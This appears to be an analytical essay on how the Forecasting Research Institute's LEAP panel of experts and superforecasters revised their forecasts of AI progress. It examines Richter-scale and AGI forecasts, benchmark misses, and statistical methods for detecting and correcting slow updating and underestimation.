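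The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI answer the same questions during the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals each did better than every AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. In a separate Metaculus tournament with hundreds of entrants, an AI system finished first on 5 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

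These contests use different questions and different people, so they can't settle the Wave 5 question. But they make it unlikely that AI's apparent rise on ForecastBench is just a product of the 2024 score. The median expert forecast of 2030 looks late, and the superforecasters' 2028 looks closer, though a single result will be weak evidence about either.

FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. This should make the benchmark fairer, but it could also change the score to beat. If the new group does better than FRI's adjustment implies, a system could beat the 2024 score and still fall short of the new one. Members made their forecasts about the 2024 score, so FRI would need to keep calculating it to judge those forecasts fairly.

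## How panelists changed their answers as new models appeared

FRI can see whether members changed their minds only by asking them the same question twice. It first repeated a question in Wave 8, in April and May 2026. The question, originally asked in the summer of 2025, was about AI's effect on human society by 2040. All the forecasts compared with results so far came from questions that FRI had asked only once.

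### The Technological Richter Scale

Members answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer and forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. The panel put most of its probability on the top four of the scale's ten levels.

| Level | Name | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles |
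| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the printing press |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans |

Each member divided 100% probability among the levels. A member's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by those probabilities. For instance, a member who gives 50% to level 7, 30% to level 8 and 20% to level 9 has an expected level of 7.7.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages, which for experts and superforecasters cover only people who completed both waves:

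| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters raised their forecasts almost twice as much as experts did, which cut the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. All three groups raised their forecasts even though by Wave 8 AI had nine fewer months to reach any given level before 2040.

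FRI asked the same people twice, so it can show how individual answers changed. Of the 264 matched experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% (about 40 people) raised their answer by more than one level, and 11% (about 29) lowered it by more than one level. The experts' average rise of 0.20 doesn't show how individuals moved. The same average could result if every expert moved 20 points of probability up by one level, if a fifth of them moved up a whole level while the rest didn't change, or if large moves in both directions nearly cancelled out.

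The 74% who stayed within one level include people who changed their minds quite a lot, because one level is a wide band. In Wave 1, the average superforecaster was only about a third of a level above the average member of the public. A panelist could move nearly three times that far and still be counted in the 74%.

The split of 40 to 29 is weak evidence of a general shift by itself. If each of those 69 people had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least that uneven would happen about 23% of the time. The averages are better evidence because they use everybody's answers. FRI's post gives no margin of error for them, but a rough estimate is possible if the changes follow a bell curve. The share of people who moved more than one level then implies a standard deviation of about 0.9. Only 60 superforecasters took part in the first three waves, so at least 204 of the 264 people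 were experts. The experts' average rise of 0.20 therefore has a standard error of about 0.06, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

Some of the individual movement is probably noise, since few people would divide 100% among ten levels in the same way twice. FRI could measure this noise by asking some members the same question again after two weeks. Such noise wouldn't raise the average, but a change in how FRI presented the question might. Murphy and colleagues report that FRI has tested whether the default values on the screen and the order of the options affect answers, and plans to publish the results.

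FRI also looked at which level each member considered most likely. Among matched experts, the share who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters was "technology of the decade" in Wave 1, with 38%, and "technology of the century" in Wave 8, with 43%. These changes look larger than the changes in the averages partly because a tiny revision can change which level a member considers most likely. For example, if a member moves from 36% on level 7 and 34% on level 8 to 34% and 36%, their most likely level changes from 7 to 8, but their expected level rises by only 0.02.

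The experts' full distributions cover everyone who answered each wave, not just matched members. In Wave 1, the average expert put 31% on level 8 and 32% on levels 9 and 10 combined. In Wave 8, both figures were 35%. About 7 points therefore moved up from the lower levels, 4 to level 8 and 3 to levels 9 and 10. Experts mainly became surer that AI will matter as much as electricity, and only slightly more inclined to compare it with agriculture.

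The question is about society, so members could have raised their answers without thinking more highly of the models. They could also have been impressed by the money going into AI or by the number of offices using it. One expert in Wave 1 wrote that investment and "the scramble for talent" already assured AI of being a technology of the decade. The 264 are also only those who stayed on the panel, and members who left may have changed their minds differently.

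### Questions that only look repeated

FRI's post on Wave 8, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, describes only one repeated question, the Richter question, which isn't about timelines despite the post's title. The post also gives forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, but there are no earlier LEAP answers to compare them with.

One Wave 8 question is easy to mistake for a repeat of a Wave 1 question. In Wave 1, members predicted what share of panelists would choose the rapid scenario over the slow and moderate ones at the end of 2030, but in Wave 8 they predicted when rapid progress would come.

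The Wave 8 dates don't solve this problem. They could be used to work out how likely members thought rapid progress was by the end of 2030, but that probability wouldn't be comparable with a predicted vote share, for the reasons titotal gives in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

The public's answers in Wave 1 are another reason for caution, because answers to the scenario question don't follow the same pattern as other forecasts of progress. Murphy and colleagues found that the public expected less from AI than the experts did on most questions. On the Richter scale, the public put 22% on levels 9 and 10, compared with the experts' 32%. But the average member of the public predicted that 26% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, 3 points more than the average expert. Members of the public may have had little idea what the panel would say and kept closer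 to an even three-way split.

LEAP's growth forecasts can mislead in the same way. In February 2026, the median economist on the panel expected US growth of 3.0% in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in Wave 10, the median expert expected growth of 5% in 2050 under rapid progress. The higher figure doesn't show that panelists became more optimistic, because it covers advanced economies as a group, is for a date 20 years later, and comes from experts of every kind.

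FRI mentions no further repeats in its post on Wave 9 or its post on Wave 10, which closed on 7 July 2026. Those posts therefore include no second set of answers for the FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts. Revised forecasts would be very informative because results on both benchmarks have greatly surprised members.

One question that Murphy and colleagues suggested repeating after a year was whether AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Readers of the new answers will have to allow for the time that has passed. Suppose that in September 2025 a panelist gave a 20% chance of this happening by the end of 2030, and thought it equally likely in any month. If a year goes by without a solution, the same view implies a chance of only about 17%, because fewer months are left, so answering 20% again would mean she had become more optimistic.

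### The forecast for artificial general intelligence

Wave 8 also produced LEAP's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI). FRI defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and running the system can cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

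The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with a 50% date of 2047 under the same assumption.

FRI's heading for this result gives 2050 as the median forecast. A reader could easily take this to mean that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the date leaves out the 20% chance that panelists never agree on it this century. Multiplying by 0.8 puts that chance back in:

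| By the end of | If panelists agree before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these numbers, the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This estimate combines medians from two questions, so it may not match any expert's view, but it is closer than 2050 to what the panel as a whole expects.

If FRI asks about AGI again, it will need to use exactly the same definition. Its post already describes the target in two ways. A footnote says that the system must beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional but looser than requiring success on 90% of those tasks in every occupation. The definition also matters for comparisons with other surveys. In 2023, conference authors gave 2047 as the median date for machines that can do every task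 better and more cheaply than people. That is almost the same year, but they answered a different question and didn't assume that it would happen this century.

### Too many releases in nine months

The Richter answers rose while AI companies released several major models. The table lists some of LEAP's surveys alongside selected releases and results.

| Survey | Dates | Releases and results around that time |
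|---|---|---|
| Wave 1, first Richter answers | June–August 2025 | GPT-5 (August) |
| Wave 4 | 20 November–20 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) |
| Survey on AI and the economy | 9 February–2 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) |
| Wave 8, second Richter answers | 20 April–11 May 2026 | GPT-5.4 (March), METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview (8 May) |

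Between the two sets of Richter answers, each member's change can be written as:

change = effect of release 1 + effect of release 2 + … + effect of everything else + noise

FRI observed only the total change, a rise of 0.20, and not the effect of each release. GPT-5.2 could have caused the whole rise, or each release could have had a small effect. Experts could instead have been responding to investment, wider use of AI or what they had learned from months of forecasting. One disappointing release could even have lowered the answers while the others raised them by more.

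Comparing groups doesn't show whether new models caused the changes. The public's answers moved much less than the experts' did, as expected if experts follow new models more closely. But experts probably also follow news about investment, chips and adoption more closely, which would have moved their answers further even if new models had no effect.

Some members named specific events in their written explanations. In Wave 2, a member forecasting the Millennium Prize question wrote that they had become significantly more optimistic because of a recent announcement about GPT-5. The member described it as the first confirmed case of a language model producing new mathematical reasoning, and seems to have meant a post by Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI. In Wave 9, several members who expected a government to soon restrict an AI release cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos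 model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived.

In both cases members named a particular event, which can't be identified from a change in an average. But people often don't know what changed their minds, and a member may mention the latest model only because they remember it. The Wave 2 member was also writing only a few weeks after the announcement, and a single explanation isn't enough to tell whether the optimism lasted.

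The explanations also help show why large changes went in both directions. Two Wave 1 experts considered almost the same period, from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 to the summer of 2025. One saw no reason in it to expect rapid progress over the next five years, while the other called the progress "qualitatively immense" and thought it could lead to highly autonomous systems. When a new model appears, some panelists may see it as the latest step in a rapid advance, while others may see a smaller improvement than they had expected. A release could therefore change many panelists' answers without changing the average.

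FRI could better identify which model releases changed panelists' answers by asking the Richter question every month, because most gaps between answers would then contain only one or two major releases. Asking the whole panel would use up one of the five or six questions in every wave. FRI could instead ask a different random sixth of the members each month, but about 230 experts took part in February, so a sixth would be only 38 people. If their expected levels had a standard deviation of 1, each monthly average would have a standard error of 0.16, nearly as large as the entire nine-month rise. FRI would also lose the main advantage of a panel, which is that it tracks the same people over time.

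### Comparing answers within one survey

Comparing early and late answers within a single LEAP wave is a better way to measure the effect of one release. Waves usually stay open for several weeks, so companies sometimes release a model when some members have answered and others haven't. Both groups see the same question and background data, but only the later group can know about the new model.

This happened in Wave 4, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Members therefore had 21 days to answer before the release and 10 days from the release onwards. To use this, FRI would need to:

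1. Record when each member first submits a forecast, and keep that forecast even if the member revises it later.
2. Decide which releases and questions to compare before looking at the answers. With many possible comparisons, a few will show a difference by chance.
3. Compare the forecasts from before and after the release.
4. Allow for differences between people who answer early and people who answer late.

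The last step matters because members choose when to answer. Staff at AI companies might be busier than professors and also expect faster progress, for example, which would raise the later forecasts with or without a new model. FRI knows how the same people answered earlier waves, so it could subtract the difference that already existed:

effect = (late − early in this wave) − (late − early for the same people in an earlier wave)

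If late responders forecast a benchmark score 6 points higher than early responders did, but had also been 4 points higher on a similar question two months before, the estimated effect of the release would be only 2 points. This subtraction works best when both waves contain the same question. Otherwise, the 4-point difference might be specific to the earlier benchmark.

Randomizing when panelists are invited would remove the need for this correction. FRI could invite a random half of the panel in the first two weeks and the other half in the next two. The two halves would be alike on average whenever a model came out, so FRI would not need to know the release date in advance. FRI should compare panelists by when it invited them rather than when they answered, because they would still decide how long to wait before answering.

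The panel is large enough to detect a big effect of a model's release on forecasts, but not a small one. If 240 experts had answered Wave 4 at a steady rate, about 163 would have answered before GPT-5.2 came out and 77 afterwards. If their forecasts of a benchmark score had a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of about 2 points, so FRI could easily miss an effect of 3 or 4 points.

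Members could have used GPT-5.2 for days before Wave 4 closed, but its score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro became known only afterward. If the early and late forecasts did not differ, that would not show that members ignore evidence, because the most relevant evidence was not yet available.

In Wave 8, members forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of about 3.1 hours. A record can't normally fall, so a member who knew about this result had no reason to forecast anything lower. The median forecast among public participants was still 3 hours, so at least half of them must have answered before 8 May, missed the news or misunderstood the question.

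The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. FRI could count the expert forecasts below 3.1 hours made before 8 May and those made from then on. If such forecasts almost disappeared, most experts had evidently heard the news and used it. If they stayed common, many experts were forecasting from the 1.5-hour figure FRI had given them at the start. Only the last 4 of the survey's 22 days fell on or after 8 May, so the later group would be small unless many people waited until the end to respond. FRI notes the timing in its post but gives only one median per group for the whole survey.

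### Forecasters who revise in public

Other forecasters publish revisions without waiting for a survey. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. At the end of that year they released a new forecasting model with later dates for the automation of coding, and in spring 2026 they moved their dates earlier. On Metaculus, forecasters' median date for the first general AI system moved later during the second half of 2025.

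LEAP's experts had raised their Richter answers by the following spring. Kokotajlo and his colleagues were forecasting when AI would reach certain abilities, whereas LEAP's members were forecasting how much it would matter by 2040, so the two groups didn't necessarily disagree about the evidence. A delay of two or three years in the late 2020s leaves plenty of time for AI to become the technology of the century by 2040.

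The starting points differed too. If progress is fast but not dramatic, a person who expects a dramatic change within two or three years will soon have to postpone their date, while someone who expects the same change around 2050 can move theirs earlier. The two forecasts would then get closer together.

The AI Futures team can explain how much of a revision came from new evidence and how much from rebuilding their model, which a survey average can't show. But they are only a few people, and other forecasters may have revised for different reasons. Metaculus has many more forecasters and lets them update at any time, so its records show how the median moved in the days around a release. But its forecasters come and go, so a rise after a release could come from enthusiasts the new model attracted to the site. LEAP can rule that out by comparing the same members' answers over time, though so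 far it has only two sets of answers to one question, collected nine months apart.

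## Whether repeated questioning reduces underestimation

Answering questions repeatedly might in itself improve panel members' forecasts. They would see results exceed their earlier forecasts, notice which arguments had misled them and forecast higher next time. The error on a question is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error is an underestimate. The hypothesis to test is that the average error on comparable questions shrinks because the same people have answered before.

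Underestimation can shrink for reasons other than repeated questioning. People forecast an end-of-December score better in November than in June because they know more by then. Some questions also get easier, because once the best score on a benchmark is 90%, nobody can underestimate the next one by more than 10 points. And if the members who expected the least progress leave the panel, the average error falls even if the remaining members forecast no better than before.

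Suppose a panel's benchmark forecasts are 12 points too low on average in its first year and 6 points too low in its second. The first-year forecasts of the members who stayed were 10 points too low. Suppose FRI also asks the second-year questions to newcomers who resemble the members who stayed, and the newcomers' forecasts are 7 points too low.

| Comparison | Average error | Likely reason for the fall |
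|---|---|---|
| All members in year 1, then only those who stayed, also in year 1 | 12 to 10 | Departures |
| Those who stayed in year 1, then newcomers in year 2 | 10 to 7 | New information or easier questions |
| Newcomers in year 2, then those who stayed in year 2 | 7 to 6 | Having answered before |

Repeated questioning accounts for only 1 of the 6 points. Without the newcomers, who have read the same news as everyone else, FRI would have attributed 4 points to it.

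LEAP has come closest to this design in the survey on AI and the economy, where its economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely as a separate sample of economists did. That comparison can't isolate the effect of practice, and nobody knows yet which group was more accurate.

### Why a good forecast shouldn't drift

Suppose Ana gives a 50% chance that some model will pass 80% on a benchmark this year, and is sure she will raise that to 60% next month. Then she already has a reason to say 60% today. She can expect her forecast to change, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by how likely they are, have to cancel out. For instance, she may see an even chance that a strong new model comes out next month. If one does, she will go up to 70%, and if none does, she will drop to 30%. The average of those is 50%, her forecast today.

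In symbols, if F_t is the forecast at time t, x is the outcome and I_t is everything the forecaster knows:

F_t = E[x | I_t], so E[F_(t+1) − F_t | I_t] = 0

A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction is probably reacting too slowly to new evidence. A short run is only weak evidence of this, since three upward revisions in a row would happen 1 time in 8 even if each revision were equally likely to go up or down.

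In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) turned this idea into a test. He called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available at the time. His weaker version of the test considers only the forecaster's own past forecasts and requires that revisions be uncorrelated with earlier ones. Nordhaus notes a similar idea in finance, that a share price which already reflects all the news shouldn't move in a predictable direction.

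Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. The correlation was positive in 50 of 51 tests, so forecasters who had just raised a forecast tended to raise it again, because they had raised it too little the first time.

The no-drift rule applies to probabilities and averages, but LEAP mostly asks for percentiles, and a median can drift even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose Ben sees a 40% chance that a new training method works and the best score reaches 80%, and a 60% chance that it fails and the score stays at 40%. His median forecast is 40%. Once he learns whether the method works, his median will either rise to 80% or stay at 40%. On average he will raise it by 16 points, even though his original forecast was sensible.

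AI forecasts may well have this lopsided shape, because a breakthrough could raise a score a lot, while a published best score rarely falls. FRI could avoid the problem by asking for the probability that a model passes a fixed score. It could also count how often outcomes exceed the median, which should be about half the time whatever the shape.

### Measuring slow updating

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed a test that has become standard in economics. It compares the error that remains after a group's latest revision with the size of that revision:

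remaining error = a + b × latest revision + noise

If the group had used all its information, b would be zero, because the revision was already public when the group made its forecast. A positive b in group averages means the group should have revised its forecast further in the same direction.

In this invented example, a panel forecasts year-end scores on four benchmarks in January and again in July:

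| Benchmark | January | July | Revision | Result | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | +10 | 63% | +13 |
| B | 30% | 36% | +6 | 43% | +7 |
| C | 60% | 62% | +2 | 65% | +3 |
| D | 50% | 48% | −2 | 49% | +1 |

The best-fitting line has an intercept of a = 2 and a slope of b = 1. For every point the panel moved in July, it should have moved about one more. The panel was still 6 points too low on average, with 2 points from constant underestimation and 4 from slow updating (the slope of 1 times the average revision of 4). These two parts need different treatment. A panel that is always 10 points too low could have b = 0, since its errors would not depend on its revisions.

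The slope also has a simple interpretation. Suppose a share λ of members repeat their old answers and the rest give the best forecast anyone could make, F*. The panel's new average is:

F_new = (1 − λ)F* + λF_old

Rearranging this gives:

F* − F_new = [λ ÷ (1 − λ)] × (F_new − F_old)

The outcome differs from F* only by what nobody could have foreseen, so b = λ ÷ (1 − λ). A slope of b = 1 means λ = ½, as if half the panel hadn't updated. The slope would be the same if every member updated but moved only half as far as they should have.

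The panel's average forecast can move too little even if every member is rational. If each member sees slightly different and unreliable evidence, each is right to give it only partial weight. The errors in that evidence cancel out when FRI averages the answers, but everyone's caution remains.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found pervasive evidence that professional forecasters in the US and other countries update slowly. Many of these forecasters predict the same few quantities every quarter for years, with results published regularly. This is evidence against the idea that repetition alone cures slow updating. Repetition might still reduce the problem, because a test of experienced forecasters can't show how slowly they updated as beginners.

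Because benchmark scores mostly go up, a panel that reacts slowly to good news about AI will be too low most of the time, even if none of its members is a sceptic. Slow updating doesn't produce the same lasting bias in economics. Inflation both rises and falls, so a slow forecaster will be too low in some years and too high in others.

FRI can't run this test on LEAP yet. It needs two forecasts of the same outcome and then the outcome, and the one question FRI has reported repeating concerns AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating benchmark questions would help, but less than their number suggests. Suppose ten of them resolve in the same year and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, because one strong model raises most scores at once. For estimating the average error, they are worth only:

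10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent questions

Asking about more benchmarks would barely help show whether repeated questioning reduces underestimation. Even a thousand benchmarks would provide only about as much evidence as 2 independent questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) mainly needs more years of data.

### Four months of argument in 2022

FRI had watched the same people revise their forecasts once before, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and answered many shorter-term questions. Hadshar, in a post co-written with FRI, describes a four-stage process in which forecasters refined their own answers and then worked in teams, which wrote up the main arguments. FRI gave prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy, so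 members had a reason to persuade each other.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory requires, but less so if participants were looking for evidence that they were right, and felt freer to do so on questions about the distant future because no result would embarrass them soon. In support of this explanation, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

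Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought the organisers had asked participants to persuade each other on too many questions (59). In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, another participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. A third participant doubted that comment threads were suitable for such complicated subjects. According to one commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts still debating in October may have been unusual.

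FRI questioned a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten reports that they mostly kept their views, despite having new information and being asked again. However, so few people are weak evidence about all 169 forecasters.

The short-term questions provide better evidence about AI progress, because 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Three concerned benchmarks: MATH; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension on long passages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened:

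| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each number is the probability a forecaster gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, well-calibrated forecasters would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups were far below that, and superforecasters gave the lower probability on all four questions.

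How strongly this counts against the superforecasters depends on how independent the four results were. If they were fully independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would have a 0.201⁴ chance, or about 1 in 600, of seeing all four come out as unlikely as 20.1% or less. But the same improvements in language models raised all four, and if the results had been perfectly correlated, the chance would be about 1 in 5. The actual chance is somewhere between the two, so the superforecasters were probably too pessimistic, but these results are much weaker evidence of that than four independent ones would be.

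The tournament did not eliminate underestimation, but it may have reduced it. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't show whether it did, because it gives one probability per group for each result and doesn't compare early forecasts with late ones.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So their low forecasts for AI didn't come from a general habit of underestimating technological progress.

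#### A threshold that a model had already crossed

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found an even larger underestimate in *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, published on 1 July 2025. Most of the study's 46 experts and 22 superforecasters expected AI to reach a certain level of biological capability in 2030 or later, but a model had already reached it in early 2025.

These forecasters predicted a date five years too late for something that happened within months, so they seem to have misjudged how capable AI already was rather than how fast it was improving. An up-to-date test result would correct that immediately. The study can't show whether repeated questioning helps, but it suggests that what FRI tells members at the start of a survey may matter more than how many surveys they have completed.

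Similarly, respondents to AI Digest's survey gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Epoch AI concludes that many respondents had underestimated how much a model could help somebody without expertise.

### What training and practice can do

The best evidence that forecasters can improve comes from geopolitical forecasting. Philip Tetlock, now FRI's chief scientist, helped run the Good Judgment Project in the IARPA tournament that produced many of LEAP's superforecasters. The project gave randomly chosen volunteers less than an hour of training in reasoning about probabilities. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in 2016 that over four years the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Separately from training, forecasters who practised more were also more accurate, but they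 partly chose how much to practise, so the keenest may have been better anyway.

This makes it plausible that LEAP's members will improve too. But a Brier score doesn't separate underestimation from other mistakes. A forecaster who learns to say 80% instead of an overconfident 95% will score better, but may still underestimate AI progress.

The geopolitical forecasters also found out fairly soon whether they had been right. Many questions about AI take longer to resolve, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe slow feedback as one reason ordinary tournaments work badly for risks to human survival. LEAP has a milder version of this problem. Wave 4 closed on 20 December 2025, before the panel's first forecasts were due to resolve at the end of the year. Members who gave low forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro in that wave had practised for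 months without seeing any of those year-end results, so their underestimates are evidence about practice without feedback.

FRI could test the effect of feedback directly. Before a wave with benchmark questions, it could show a random half of the members their old forecasts next to the results. If that half then made smaller errors, feedback would be the likely reason, because both halves would have the same questions, news and experience. The panel is large enough to show a big improvement but could easily miss a small one, as with the effect of a model's release.

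### Are the known misses typical?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) offers only narrow evidence for its claim that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Its post on Wave 4 cites the LiveCodeBench Pro result and the three benchmarks from the 2022 tournament. Establishing the claim would require an average error over all resolved questions, which FRI's posts on LEAP do not give.

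Even if a panel were perfectly calibrated, about five results in 20 would land above the 75th percentile of its forecasts. Writing only about those five could make the panel seem to underestimate progress. There is no evidence that FRI chose its examples this way, but surprising results make better posts. Good Judgment has complained that FRI's post on another wave was more striking than the full report.

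Counting errors before questions close also makes a panel look too prone to underestimation, and FRI can't avoid this by being careful about what it publishes. Suppose ten questions ask for the best score by the end of December, and the panel's forecasts will turn out too low on five and too high on five. By September, models may already have passed the forecast on three. Those three are confirmed underestimates, because a best score can't fall. But nobody can confirm an overestimate until the end of December, since a new model might still come out. A September tally would therefore show three underestimates and no overestimates, even though the panel is unbiased.

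Several of LEAP's best-known misses, including the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast for 2030, were identified before their deadlines. They are real misses, but a fair count has to wait until the deadline and include every question due on that date. The FrontierMath forecast for 2025 has reached its deadline and was too low, but so far there are few others to compare with it.

Some groups have done much better. AI Digest's respondents forecast a score of 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, and the result was 1.13. They were too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (they forecast 60%, and the result was 72.6%), and too high on one of the other benchmarks. They answered only once and were not a standing panel, so people evidently don't need repeated questioning to forecast benchmarks fairly well. However, this group's optimism helped in a year of fast progress.

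#### Benchmarks and real-world effects

A forecaster can expect low benchmark scores but large effects from AI, or the reverse. The Wave 4 panel, which forecast such low coding scores, also expected extensive data centre construction. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That is slightly above the middle of the International Energy Agency's projections, which range from 62 to 108 gigawatts.

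AI Digest's respondents forecast most benchmarks closely but greatly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, which was based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $6.4 billion by the end of that year. If respondents had expected the same growth from the higher figure, they would have forecast about $21.8 billion, which would have removed 40% of the error. The rest came from respondents expecting revenue to grow by a factor of about 3.4 when it grew by nearly 5.

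The forecasters also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Their median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. So they were roughly right about what models could do, but their forecasts were far too low for what customers would pay and too high for public concern. Raising every AI forecast by a standard amount would have made the forecast of public concern less accurate.

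The 2022 tournament gives another reason to treat benchmark forecasts separately from forecasts of AI's effects. Experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same forecasts of benchmark scores for 2030, but very different estimates of the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Hadshar reports that among those who answered a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median was 0.225% and the experts' was 2%. When FRI told them to assume that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%. Assuming faster progress therefore left most of their disagreement in place. LEAP's members may learn to forecast benchmarks better without improving their forecasts of AI's effects.

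### Weighting good forecasters or correcting the group

Without waiting for members to improve, FRI could give more weight to those with the best records, or estimate how far off the whole panel tends to be and adjust its forecast.

After Wave 4, FRI said it wanted to identify the most accurate members and see what they believe about other topics. Weighting forecasts by job title would be simpler but would probably not help, because the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups of participants in the 2022 tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. FRI would have to weight members individually, but each wave has only five or six questions, many about distant years, so each member will have few scored forecasts for some time.

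Weighting forecasters by a short track record can reward optimism instead of skill. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe forecast 50%, 60% and 70%, and the result is 85%. Chloe was closest, so FRI gives her most of the weight. If she is simply an optimist, the weighting will improve the panel's forecasts for as long as AI keeps beating expectations and worsen them in the first year it doesn't. Weighting also can't raise the panel's forecast above its highest member's, so even giving Chloe all the weight leaves it 15 points too low.

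Metaculus already considers past performance when it combines forecasts, and reports that its AI forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. It also extremises them, moving probabilities away from 50% to compensate for known biases in human judgment. Extremising helps when a crowd's probabilities are too close to 50%, but it would make this kind of underestimation worse. The superforecasters gave the MATH result a 9.3% chance. Squaring the odds, one simple way to extremise, would have cut that to about 1%.

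Correcting the group's forecast is more direct. If a panel's forecasts averaged 40% and the results averaged 50%, FRI could add 10 points to the next forecast, but a forecast of 95% would then become 105%, which is impossible. Adjusting the odds avoids this. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A score of 40% has odds of 0.67, and a score of 50% has odds of 1, which is 1.5 times as high. Multiplying a new forecast's odds by 1.5 turns 80% into 86% and 95% into 97%.

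The difficulty is estimating the correction. Take the ten benchmark questions that were worth only 1.8 independent ones, and suppose that their errors have a standard deviation of 15 points. The average error then has a standard error of:

15 ÷ √1.8 = 11 points

Even if the panel has a lasting bias of 10 points, a correction that is typically off by 11 points would make its forecasts slightly worse on average. Applying half the measured error would be better, and would cut the typical bias from 10 points to about 7.5 if next year's surprises are unrelated to this year's.

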